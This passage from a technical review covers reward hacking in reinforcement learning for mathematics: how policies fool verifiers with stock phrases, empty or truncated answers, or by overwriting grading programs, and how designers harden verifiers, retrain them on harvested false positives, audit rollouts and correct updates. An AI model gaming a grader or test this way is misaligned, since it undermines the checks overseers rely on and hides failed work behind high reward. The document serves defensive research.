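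That experiment filtered the list of exploits, not the responses. A real cleaner couldn't use the same filter, because correct solutions often contain words such as "answer" and "no". The team also ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on inputs with special markers removed and spacing standardised, and its rate went from 96% to 97%. They did not repeat this with Omni-Judge. Cleaning would probably protect Omni-Judge, since template imitations cause most of its errors, but no one has measured how well, or how many correct answers a cleaner would damage.

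In tests by Zhao and colleagues, removing the question from the verifier's prompt had a larger effect. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that large models sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's, which they can't do without the question.

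The change helped much less on NaturalReasoning, where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. It could also cause false negatives when the verifier needs the question to judge whether two answers are equivalent, for instance because the question names the unit. Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the shorter prompt, so a designer should measure recall before adopting it.

Asking the verifier to reason before giving a verdict was less reliable. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K. The average rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell, but only from 66.8% to 50.9%.

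### Known exploits are a small sample

Master-RM-7B accepted almost none of the ten test responses on the 5,000 MATH problems. Testing on that many problems gives precise acceptance rates for those ten responses, but ten is too small a sample to show much about how the model would judge other responses.

Li and colleagues tested Master-RM with their own, much larger pool of strings. At least one string fooled it on 9.6% of MATH problems, compared with 10.8% for Multi-sub RM, so the truncated sentences had added little protection against these strings. The 9.6% can't be compared directly with the near-zero rates for single responses, because a larger pool has more chances to include something that works. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the best single string worked on 33% of MATH problems, while at least one of the full pool of 936 worked on nearly all of them. The 9.6% also applies only when the string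 is the entire response. When the team added strings to the end of an ordinary wrong answer, neither Master-RM nor Multi-sub RM accepted any.

New exploits are also easy to find by searching for text similar to known ones. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences for text similar to three of their test responses, and six of the matches fooled GPT-4o on an average of 26% of GSM8K problems. They did not test these six on Master-RM. A fresh search still found strings that worked on roughly one problem in ten against the verifiers that Li and colleagues hardened.

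Even with a large pool, a fixed test can rank verifiers in the wrong order for training. General-Verifier had the lowest false-positive rates in Li and colleagues' fixed test, below 4% on every dataset. When they used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the responses were false positives. The policy's solutions broke off before reaching an answer, and General-Verifier supplied one in its reasoning and then accepted it. Omni-Judge's runs did not collapse, although it had failed on more than 96% of problems in all three mathematical datasets of the fixed test.

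The pool contained short strings, so testing on it could not show how General-Verifier handles unfinished solutions. Huang and colleagues saw no such exploit in their hybrid runs with the same model, possibly because their verifiers received only an extracted answer. Rejecting responses without a final answer would probably also have blocked the exploit.

A better way to test a hardened verifier is to leave a whole class of exploits out of its training and then measure how often it accepts them. Li and colleagues mostly tested on unfamiliar strings from classes included in training, which is an easier test to pass. The verifier should also be given empty, truncated and off-topic responses sampled from the policy. A short trial run that also tracks the oracle reward can then show whether the policy finds an exploit that the tests missed.

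## Retraining the verifier on the policy's own false positives during the run

Hardening a verifier before the run can't remove exploits that nobody has found yet, and the policy may find one. Once someone notices, a designer can collect the wrong answers that the verifier accepted, retrain the verifier to reject them and continue the run.

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that retrained a mathematical verifier on the policy's own false positives during the run. Gupta and Joshi count seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, but do not describe any of them as collecting false positives partway through a run. The evidence for the procedure therefore comes from studies of its separate steps and from related methods.

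Two of those methods also change the verifier during training, and people often confuse them with retraining on collected false positives:

| Method | Wrong answers the verifier learns from | When it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on harvested false positives | The policy's own responses that the verifier accepted and a trusted source marked wrong | After an exploit appears |
| Continuous updating on constructed pairs | Correct responses that another model has rewritten to be wrong | At every step |
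| Joint training | Any wrong response from the policy | On a fixed schedule |

Only harvesting is sure to show the verifier the exploit that the policy is using.

Two other studies use methods close to harvesting. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a model-based verifier on responses from the policy it would later grade. It worked better as a reward than a verifier trained on other responses, and better than a larger model that was only prompted. But they trained it before the policy's run and did not single out false positives. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) alternates between searching for exploits, repairing the verifier and checking that legitimate solutions still pass. It applies this method to software tasks for agents and leaves its use during reinforcement learning to future work.

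### One round of retraining

A round has seven steps:

1. Pause the run and sample accepted rollouts from recent steps.
2. Have a more trusted source label each one as right or wrong.
3. Collect the false positives and sort them by how they fool the verifier.
4. Add correct answers, including many in unusual forms.
5. Retrain the verifier on the mixture.
6. Test it on ordinary responses and on every exploit from earlier rounds.
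7. Replace the old verifier and resume, from an earlier checkpoint if the policy has already learned the exploit.

With a rule-based verifier, the fifth step means editing the rules, but the other steps stay the same.

### How many labels a round needs

At a hacked share of 2%, one accepted rollout in 50 is wrong, so most labels go to correct answers. The table shows how many accepted rollouts someone has to label, assuming a random sample and perfect labels.

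| Goal | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one false positive | 149 |
| 100 false positives on average | 5,000 |
| 95% chance of finding at least 100 | about 5,900 |
| 95% chance of seeing an exploit behind 5% of the false positives | about 3,000 |

A hundred false positives is a reasonable target if they include several kinds of exploit. Li and colleagues trained each hardened verifier on about 3,330 wrong answers containing an exploit, and harvesting that many would take about 166,500 labels. But they reused a much smaller set of strings on different problems. A designer can likewise attach each harvested trigger to many other questions, provided the resulting answers really are wrong.

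Small labelling errors matter a great deal when only 2% of accepted rollouts are hacked. Suppose the labeller catches every wrong answer but also marks 1% of correct answers as wrong. Among 5,000 accepted rollouts, it would flag the 100 false positives and 49 of the 4,900 correct answers. About a third of the flagged responses would then train the verifier to reject correct answers. A person could fix this by reviewing the 149 flagged responses. At a minute each, that would take about two and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for all 5,000.

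In a hybrid verifier, a designer can reduce the number of labels further by concentrating on the answers that only the model accepted. Suppose these make up 6% of the accepted answers and include all the wrong ones. Out of 5,000 accepted rollouts, the designer then labels 300, of which 100 are wrong. The rules can also accept wrong answers, so the designer still needs to label a small random sample of the other rollouts.

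Collecting the rollouts also takes time. With 256 rollouts per step and half of them accepted, it takes 39 steps to collect 5,000 accepted rollouts, and the near-miss exploit in the decimal sums took over within about 50 steps. Waiting means fewer labels are needed to find false positives, since 500 labels yield 100 of them once 20% of accepted rollouts are hacked, but by then training has done more damage to the policy.

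A designer could also use the labels without retraining the verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* keeps a flawed verifier fixed and uses labels from an audit to correct the policy's update. This correction reduced reward hacking and increased correctness in contextual bandits, a simplified setting where the policy makes a single choice for each problem.

### Labels that share the verifier's blind spot

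The labeller may accept the same wrong answers as the verifier. If 100 of 5,000 labelled responses use an exploit and the labeller catches only 10% of them, it identifies ten false positives and marks the other 90 as correct. If those 90 enter the retraining data as positive examples, the new verifier learns to accept the exploit more reliably.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a safe labeller, since GPT-4o accepted many of the stock phrases that Zhao and colleagues tested. Adding more models to a vote may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models made such similar errors that their votes together were worth about two independent votes.

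The risk is greatest when the policy supplies its own labels. Gupta and Joshi also describe a run that rewarded answers that matched the policy's own majority answer. Within about 260 steps, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48%, while the training reward kept rising.

It is therefore safer to use a labeller from a different model family and to have people check some of the answers it accepts. They should read the shortest, longest and least mathematical answers first, because those have often been exploits. The labeller could also solve the problem without seeing the response, though this only helps on problems it can solve.

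### Keeping correct answers in unusual forms

False positives are often unusual in form. If the retraining data contain few unusual correct answers, the verifier may learn to reject all unusual answers, which would lower its recall.

The easiest way to get more positive examples is to rewrite reference answers without changing their value, as Xin did. These rewrites may not match what the policy writes, so the mixture should also include correct answers from the policy that the verifier rejected. Rechecking a sample of rejections with a small model, as Cai and colleagues did, can find some of these, but someone should check the answers this model accepts before adding them to the mixture.

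Pairing the examples also helps separate form from correctness. If a false positive gives a wrong value in a long sentence, the data should include a similar sentence with the right value for the same problem, so that the verifier can't tell the two apart by length or style.

### Exploits that come back

Retraining on a new exploit can make the verifier worse at detecting earlier ones. The training data for each round should therefore include examples of every exploit found so far. It should leave out some variants of each for the test in step six, since the verifier may have memorised the ones it trained on.

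The test has to be large enough to detect an old exploit that has only partly returned. If the new verifier accepts none of 200 examples of that exploit, its true acceptance rate could still be about 1.5%, which may be enough for the policy to learn the exploit again. An average over all exploits can also hide one that has come back, so each kind of exploit needs its own result.

### Replacing the verifier and resuming

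Training rewards from before and after the verifier is replaced are not comparable. Suppose the old verifier accepted 600 of 1,000 saved rollouts, 12 of them wrong, and the new one rejects those 12 and 18 correct ones. The reward falls from 0.60 to 0.57, although the policy hasn't changed. To separate this drop from a real change in the policy, the designer can score the same saved rollouts with both versions. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would favour checkpoints scored by the more lenient verifier. The same version has to score every rollout in a GRPO group, because otherwise a difference between verifiers would count as a difference between responses.

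Replacing the verifier may not be enough if the exploit is already common. Suppose the policy uses the exploit in 99% of its responses and answers 40% of the others correctly. Under a perfect new verifier, only 3% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, so the policy learns almost nothing. If the policy instead uses the exploit in 20% of responses, 95% of groups contain a correct answer. Resuming from a checkpoint where the exploit was still rare is therefore likely to be faster, even though it discards some training.

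Experiments by Egashira and colleagues also suggest that a policy drops a learned exploit slowly. Gupta and Joshi report that in these experiments, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the policy kept writing the trigger. But the flawed verifier still graded the other steps, so replacing it entirely should work better.

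### Cooper: constructed pairs at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the verifier at every training step without looking for false positives. Its verifier, VerifyRM, is a discriminative model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the question, the reference answer and the whole response, then outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is the policy's reward.

To train VerifyRM before the run, its developers collected about 65,000 responses from 11 models and kept the 58,738 on which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B, a small language model, gave the same verdict. This filter made the labels more reliable but also removed 5,883 responses that only Qwen3-4B accepted, which probably included many correct answers in unusual forms.

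During the run, they relied on Math-Verify's high precision to find positive examples. On the mathematical part of a human-annotated test set, Math-Verify accepted 360 responses, of which 345 were correct (96%). It found only 63% of the correct responses. At every step, the method does the following for each problem:

1. The policy writes 16 rollouts, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO computes the policy's update from the scores.
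2. The method picks one rollout at random from those that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites that rollout so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again. The result is the negative example.
4. VerifyRM learns to score the positive example above the negative one. If the method can't form a valid pair, it skips the problem.

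Let s⁺ and s⁻ be VerifyRM's scores for the positive and negative examples before it converts them to the range from 0 to 1. The update reduces the loss

L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where σ is the function that makes this conversion. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If they are equal, it is 0.69, and it is larger still if the negative example scores higher. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the update doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. GRPO compares scores only within a group, which limits the harm from any drift.

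The negative examples are less certain than the positive ones. In the same test, 204 of the 738 responses that Math-Verify rejected were correct. If the assistant changes only the form of an answer, Math-Verify may reject the rewrite, and VerifyRM then learns to reject a correct answer. The share of such mistakes among the negative examples should be well below 204 in 738, because the assistant was trying to write wrong answers, but Hong and colleagues don't report it.

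Two small policies trained on 10,000 problems for ten passes, or about 195 steps. The assistant was the same model as the initial policy. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

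These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper's printed averages for Qwen, 54.93% before training and 38.91% with the fixed verifier, don't match those scores.

With the fixed verifier, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52%. The policy scored 29.7% in the final results. With the updated verifier, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept rising. VerifyRM's accuracy on the human-annotated test stayed close to 89.7% throughout, so the updates did not noticeably harm its ordinary grading.

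The collapse is also evidence against trusting a verifier just because it is discriminative. VerifyRM scored higher than xVerify-3B-Ia on the human-annotated test (89.4% against 82.2%), but policies exploited it, while the hybrid run with xVerify showed no sign of exploitation. One possible reason is that VerifyRM judged whole responses without a rule-based check first.

Hong and colleagues don't describe the exploit or explain in detail why the updates stopped it. Rewriting correct responses into wrong ones may have helped if the exploit appeared alongside ordinary solutions. The wrong versions would still contain the trigger, so VerifyRM would learn that the trigger isn't evidence of a correct answer. Rewriting wouldn't protect against an exploit that replaces the solution, such as the single symbols that fooled the verifier fine-tuned by Huang and colleagues. If every rollout used such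 an exploit, Math-Verify would accept none of them and the updates would stop.

Updating VerifyRM clearly beat keeping it fixed, but beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point. Rounding VerifyRM's scores to 0 or 1 shrank the lead over Math-Verify for Qwen from 0.54 to 0.38 points. The team reports no repeated runs, so these small differences could be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation but don't measure it. With 512 problems per step, VerifyRM has to score 8,192 rollouts and learn from up to 512 pairs. The assistant also writes one response for every 16 from the policy, which adds about 6% more responses, or more when it has to retry. For problems that Math-Verify can mark well, a half-point gain may not justify the extra computation. The method makes more sense where rules miss many correct answers but still accept enough to supply positive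 examples.

### Joint training of policy and verifier

*RL Tango* (2025) trains both the policy and a generative verifier with reinforcement learning. The policy is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the verifier starts as Qwen2.5-7B. The verifier reads the question and the solution, marks each step and then gives an overall verdict. It earns a reward when that verdict agrees with a rule-based check of the final answer against the reference answer. After 40 warm-up steps, the verifier updates once for every three policy updates.

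Rules still mark the final answers, and the verifier adds a smaller reward for each step of the solution. With GRPO, the weight on the step rewards falls from 0.1 to 0.001 during the run to limit reward hacking. The trained verifier doesn't correct the rules' errors, because it learns to accept the wrong answers they accept.

Early in *RL Tango*'s training, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject everything. To prevent this, the paper gives the rarer verdict more weight, in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency. If 10% of solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as a wrong one. Retraining on harvested false positives could cause the same failure if wrong answers greatly outnumber correct ones.

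In *RL Tango*, a policy trained with a verifier that was updated during the run averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 200 policy steps, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with only rule-based rewards. In a separate test on a simple letter-copying task, a policy trained with a frozen verifier finished below one trained without any verifier. These results support updating a verifier that scores reasoning steps, but *RL Tango* doesn't measure how often the policy was rewarded for wrong answers. The paper also suggests that randomness in a generative verifier's verdicts makes exploitation harder, but doesn't test this separately.

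Other joint training methods have different aims. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains one model as both policy and verifier, using the majority answer as the label instead of a reference answer. It skips problems where the verifier role rejects the majority answer, but the two roles share parameters and may miss the same errors. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps a correctness reward and adds a second model that learns to tell the policy's responses from human demonstrations. That model rewards responses that resemble human work, so it supplements the verifier without correcting its errors.

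### Retraining a verifier for proofs

A proof is harder to grade than a final answer because there is no short reference to compare it with. The verifier has to look for errors in the argument, and one invalid step makes a proof wrong even if its conclusion is true. The policy can therefore gain reward by hiding a gap as well as by writing nonsense.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists a proof's faults and gives it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They began with proofs that mathematicians had scored. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earned

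1 − |s′ − s|

so a score of 0.5 for a fatally flawed proof earned half the reward.

This reward still let the verifier earn credit for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. The ratings aren't independent evidence, because they came from the second model.

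The team then alternated between training the verifier and training the policy that writes proofs. As the policy improved, it wrote proofs whose errors were harder to find, and these became new training data for the verifier. In the last two rounds, the labels came from an automatic procedure with no human annotation:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof several times.
2. Further checks test every analysis that reports a fault, and a majority of them must confirm it.
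3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets 1. Otherwise the team discards it or sends it to experts.

Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier catches a fault only some of the time. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the fault, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier never detects that kind of fault, the proof is labelled 1 however many analyses it writes, and the next verifier is trained on a wrong label. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure.

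The reward also gave a weight of 0.24 to how accurately the policy judged its own proof, and 0.76 to the proof's score. A policy that writes a fatally flawed proof and correctly reports the flaw earns 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect earns nothing. But if the verifier misses the flaw, the policy that claims the proof is perfect earns the full reward of 1.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. The results show that policies trained this way can write valid proofs, though the contest runs also used extensive search and checking. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison policy with the verifier frozen after the first round, so the effect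 of retraining it is unknown.

Their method is closer to harvesting than *Cooper* or *RL Tango* is, because the verifier learns from the policy's own hardest cases, labeled by a more thorough check. Unlike harvesting, it retrains on a schedule and uses correct proofs as well as false positives. For problems with short answers, a designer could use the same repeated analyses to label accepted rollouts, but should keep the rules and some human review as independent checks.

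## Detecting a new exploit while training continues

A designer can retrain a verifier on the policy's false positives only after someone notices them, and the reward curve doesn't reveal them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published in September 2026, proves more generally that no method that uses only a run's own records is guaranteed to detect errors the verifier accepts.

### When the hacked share grows

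The paper sorts responses into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts, which it calls hacks (H), and rejected ones (N). The hacked share is then

q = P(H) / (P(G) + P(H))

Training raises the probability of acceptance, P(G) + P(H), but the reward is the same for both groups. For each group, let s be the gradient of its log-probability, which gives the direction and rate at which small changes to the policy's parameters make that group more likely. Under exact gradient updates, the hacked share grows when

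(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. When it is negative, learning to solve problems counteracts the exploit. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It increases with q because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. In the simplest case, where the policy chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected response, the hacked share grows whenever the hack is more common than the correct answer.

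The team tested the condition on a small policy that picks from a fixed list of responses to each problem. At the start of training, leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4q, so the hacked share, q, had to be above a quarter to grow. When q started at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. When it started at 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell while reward kept rising. When it started at 50%, correctness fell from the beginning.

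Accuracy can improve even while the hacked share grows. If the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all responses are correct. If acceptance then rises to 70% and the hacked share to 15%, 59.5% are correct. Accuracy falls only if the hacked share grows enough to outweigh the extra acceptances. With acceptance at 70% and a hacked share of 25%, only 52.5% would be correct.

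### Why the training record is not enough

Checking the growth condition during a run requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong, and the training record doesn't contain that information. For example, if the policy's answer and the reference answer are both 14 and the verifier accepts the response, the record looks the same whether the true answer is 14 or 12.

The proof extends this to a whole run. If two runs have the same policy, problems, verifier and random choices, the verifier gives the same rewards in both, even if every accepted answer is right in one run and some are wrong in the other. The updates are therefore the same, and so are the next responses. An alarm that uses only these records goes off in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

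Even when we know that some accepted answers are wrong, the records don't show which ones. The records would be the same if the right and wrong answers among the accepted responses swapped places, so an update that makes hacks rarer in one case would make correct answers rarer in the other.

The limit also applies to a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. If the KL divergence from that point is K, the probability of a hack has changed by at most √(K/2). At K = 0.02 that is ten percentage points, and at K = 2 the bound allows any change. A tight penalty can therefore slow an exploit but can't guarantee that the exploit shrinks.

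These results assume that the verifier stays fixed, that it never rejects a correct answer, and that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond its verdicts. The second assumption simplifies the mathematics, and the limit on detection holds without it, but the third is essential. A person who sees in the records that the verifier accepted an empty response knows that the response can't be correct, which rules out the case in which every accepted answer is right. Practical warning signs depend on such knowledge, so they are only as reliable as that knowledge.

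### Jumps in reward and changes in length

A sudden rise in reward is suspicious because people expect mathematical skill to improve gradually. In a clear example, Huang and colleagues' hybrid run with a fine-tuned verifier, reward jumped just as GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell. But a policy can also make rapid progress by learning to write answers in a form the verifier accepts. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every correct answer written in English, false negatives fell quickly once the policy found a way around the rule, and its arithmetic then improved.

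A rise in suspected exploitation may be a real warning even if it fades. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could overwrite the program that graded them. The policies' early attempts failed and the behaviour became less common, but it later returned and succeeded. One model ended up hacking in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of its programming problems.

A collapse in response length is a warning sign because most problems need some working. In the run where the policy learned to write only introductions, Zhao and colleagues saw the KL divergence surge as responses shrank. Both measures looked very different in a run that didn't collapse.

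Short responses can have other causes. The length penalty that Yu tested shortened some final responses to three tokens without any fault in the verifier. Exploits can also be long. One exploit against the fine-tuned verifier was a long string of random characters, and the programming keyword in the decimal sums led the policy to write whole programs.

Average response length also reacts slowly. If 5% of responses are empty and the rest average 600 tokens, the overall average is still 570. The share of accepted responses below some minimum length would show this shift much sooner. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's word choices are, is another common indicator of whether a run is going well, but Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it.

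### Acceptances that come only from the model

In a hybrid verifier, a rise in the number of answers that only the model accepts is a warning sign, because the rules rarely accept nonsense. The false rewards in the hybrid run that collapsed must have come from such answers.

The number of answers that the rules reject but the verifier model accepts can reveal an exploit before the total reward does. Suppose the rules accept 500 answers in a step and the verifier model accepts another 20. If an exploit gets the verifier model to accept 40 more, the total rises by only about 8%, but the number accepted by the verifier model alone triples.

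On a dataset of integer answers, a model verifier that accepts more answers than the rule-based verifier is almost certainly accepting wrong ones. On other datasets, the model can accept more answers without being wrong. Math-Verify's recall on WebInstruct-Verified was only 47%, so for every 100 correct answers, a perfect model would accept 53 that Math-Verify rejects.

The model's share can also grow without an exploit, since rules tend to miss more correct answers as a policy gets stronger. The count also misses any exploit that gets past the rules, so it is better to compare it with its level early in the run than with a fixed limit.

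### Disagreement between verifiers

A second verifier that is not used in training can grade the same rollouts. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, most of the responses that verifiers disagreed on were wrong, which suggests that some verifiers were accepting wrong answers. A growing number of disagreements is therefore a good reason to read those responses.

However, many disagreements between verifiers are harmless. In Xin's audit of rewritten reference answers, two settings of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, even though every rewrite was correct. Verifiers can also agree because they share a weakness. For example, GPT-4o accepted responses consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time, and it might share this weakness with many of the verifiers that Zhao and colleagues tested.

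Language models can also look for exploits by reading whole runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in one study without seeing the verifier. Another detector looked for artificial exploits by programming agents, and its score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it compared ten attempts at once. Its score for exploits that depended on the meaning of the code stayed between 0 and 0.4.

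### Flat accuracy on held-out problems

If reward keeps rising but accuracy on problems outside the training set does not, the policy may have learned something other than mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where policies trained on logic puzzles had to infer a rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only the labels the rule produced, so policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule. From about step 250, true performance stalled while the reward kept rising, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10.

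Held-out accuracy provides independent evidence only if something other than the training verifier grades the answers. Otherwise an exploit raises both the training reward and held-out accuracy. In another case from the survey, the reward came from a model that scored reasoning steps, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. A separate check of the final answers made the drop visible.

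Flat held-out accuracy doesn't always mean an exploit is spreading. Zhang's incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward but not held-out accuracy, even though the hacked share wasn't growing. Chance can also hide real progress. If a policy is right half the time, its measured accuracy on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a two-point gain may not show up.

Rising accuracy can mislead too, as when random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500. Problems published after the model's training data was collected are a safer test. An average can also hide losses on individual problems. In one study, policies that supplied their own labels lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Tracking each problem separately would reveal such losses.

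### How many responses to audit

An audit adds knowledge of correctness directly, by having a person or a more trusted verifier label a sample of accepted responses. If a share q of accepted responses is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, n has to be at least

log 0.05 / log(1 − q)

which is roughly 3 / q when q is small. The last column of the table shows how many audits the same chance requires if the auditor misses 35% of wrong answers, as GPT-4o did with some punctuation.

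| Hacked share | Audits with perfect labels | Audits if the auditor misses 35% of hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 45 |
| 5% | 59 | 91 |
| 1% | 299 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,608 |

The share of accepted responses that are hacks changes as auditing continues. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten steps. A designer who audits 20 accepted responses per step has a 95% chance of finding a hack by step 36, after 720 audits, when the share is just over 1%. Auditing five per step takes only 275 audits to reach the same chance, but not until step 55, when the share is about 4%.

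Warning signs can direct audits to the responses most likely to be hacks. The sample can still give a fair estimate of the hacked share if every accepted response has a known chance of selection and each wrong answer found counts as one divided by that chance. For example, a designer might audit half of the answers that only the model accepted and 2% of those that the rules accepted. If the audit found ten wrong answers in the first group and one in the second, they would count as 20 and 50, for an estimated total of 70. That total depends heavily on the one answer from the second group, so very low selection rates make the result unreliable. Responses with no chance of selection add nothing to the estimate, however many of them are wrong.

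### The floor set by an imperfect oracle

When Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's marks against people's on 1,000 examples, Cohen's kappa was 0.93. To convert this into an error rate, suppose that half the examples are correct. Chance alone then gives 50% agreement, and the actual agreement is

0.93 + 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.965

GPT-4o then disagrees with people on 3.5% of responses. Suppose that people are always right and that GPT-4o makes mistakes equally often on correct and wrong answers. In an audit of 1,000 accepted responses with no hacks, it would wrongly flag 35. If 1% of the responses were hacks, it would flag about 44, and only about ten of those would be real hacks. Chance moves such counts by about six in either direction.

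Because this oracle makes mistakes, a single flag doesn't prove that the verifier has accepted a wrong answer, as it would with perfect labels. The designer has to show that the oracle flags more answers than its mistakes alone would produce. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 2,600 audits to have an 80% chance of detecting a hacked share of 1%, and about 240,000 for a share of 0.1%.

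Even that calculation assumes that the 3.5% error rate is exact. A rate measured on 1,000 examples is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, and auditing more responses with the same oracle doesn't reduce this uncertainty. An auditor who sees only the oracle's flags therefore can't distinguish a hacked share much below 1% from the oracle's own mistakes.

Having a person review the flagged responses avoids much of this problem. The designer can also audit the policy at the start of the run and look for an increase from that baseline, which cancels out the oracle's errors if they stay constant. But the errors may change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and recognised 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

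Human review of the flags doesn't help with exploits that the oracle accepts. The kappa of 0.93 comes from ordinary answers, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o would catch an exploit. If it caught only one hack in ten, finding one at a hacked share of 1% would take about 3,000 audits. The policy may also learn to fool the oracle without training against it. In a creative-writing study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained with reasoning models as verifiers also fooled the more trusted model meant to measure their true quality.

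### Stopping, rolling back and patching

A single confirmed false positive may come from one wrong reference answer, so it isn't always a reason to stop a run. If the same trigger works on several unrelated problems, pausing the run does much less harm than continuing to reward the exploit.

Once people know the exploit's trigger, they can search the saved rollouts for it and plot how often it appeared at each step, without new labels. The plot shows the last checkpoint where the exploit was still rare, which is the one to return to.

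Before training resumes, the verifier needs a patch, such as a new rule or retraining on the false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated procedure repaired nine of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. In the logic puzzles, a verifier designed to close the loophole kept the gap between reward and true performance near zero.

### Correcting the policy's update

If nobody can describe the trigger well enough to patch it, labels from audits can still change what the policy learns. The method that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes for this, projected audit correction, estimates two gradients from each batch of rollouts:

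- g, the direction that raises the probability of acceptance
- h, the direction that raises the probability of a hack, estimated from the audited responses

The obvious correction is to move the policy against h. But hacks and correct answers depend on the same parameters, so this can make correct answers rarer as well. The method therefore first removes the part of h that lies along g:

v = h − (g · h / |g|²) · g

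It then subtracts a multiple of v from the ordinary update. Small steps along v don't change the probability of acceptance, so any probability that hacks lose must go to correct answers.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 1). Then v = (1, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1). A small step against v lowers the probability of a hack by one unit and raises the probability of a correct answer by one unit. A step against h lowers the probability of a hack by two units, but it leaves the probability of a correct answer unchanged and lowers the probability of acceptance by two units.

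The guarantee requires audits to cover every hack that the policy writes and the correction to be strong enough throughout. The hacked share at time t is then at most

q(0) · e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the size of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on hacks, and D is the maximum push towards hacks from the verifier's reward. The initial hacked share fades, but a remainder of up to D / 4λκ can persist as long as the verifier keeps rewarding hacks.

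The team tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and a mistake earlier on, so copying the hint earned the reward. The model first learned from examples of correct, hacked and rejected responses, then trained for 20 rounds with 16 responses each. The table gives averages over five runs on new problems.

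| Training | Responses audited | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction without projection | all accepted | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | all accepted | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction without projection | a quarter of accepted | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | a quarter of accepted | 95.2% | 4.4% |

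GRPO alone reached 99.4% acceptance, which would have looked like a great success in the training record. Auditing only a quarter of accepted responses reduced the average number of labels for the projected correction from 292.6 to 72.0 per run and lowered accuracy by only two points.

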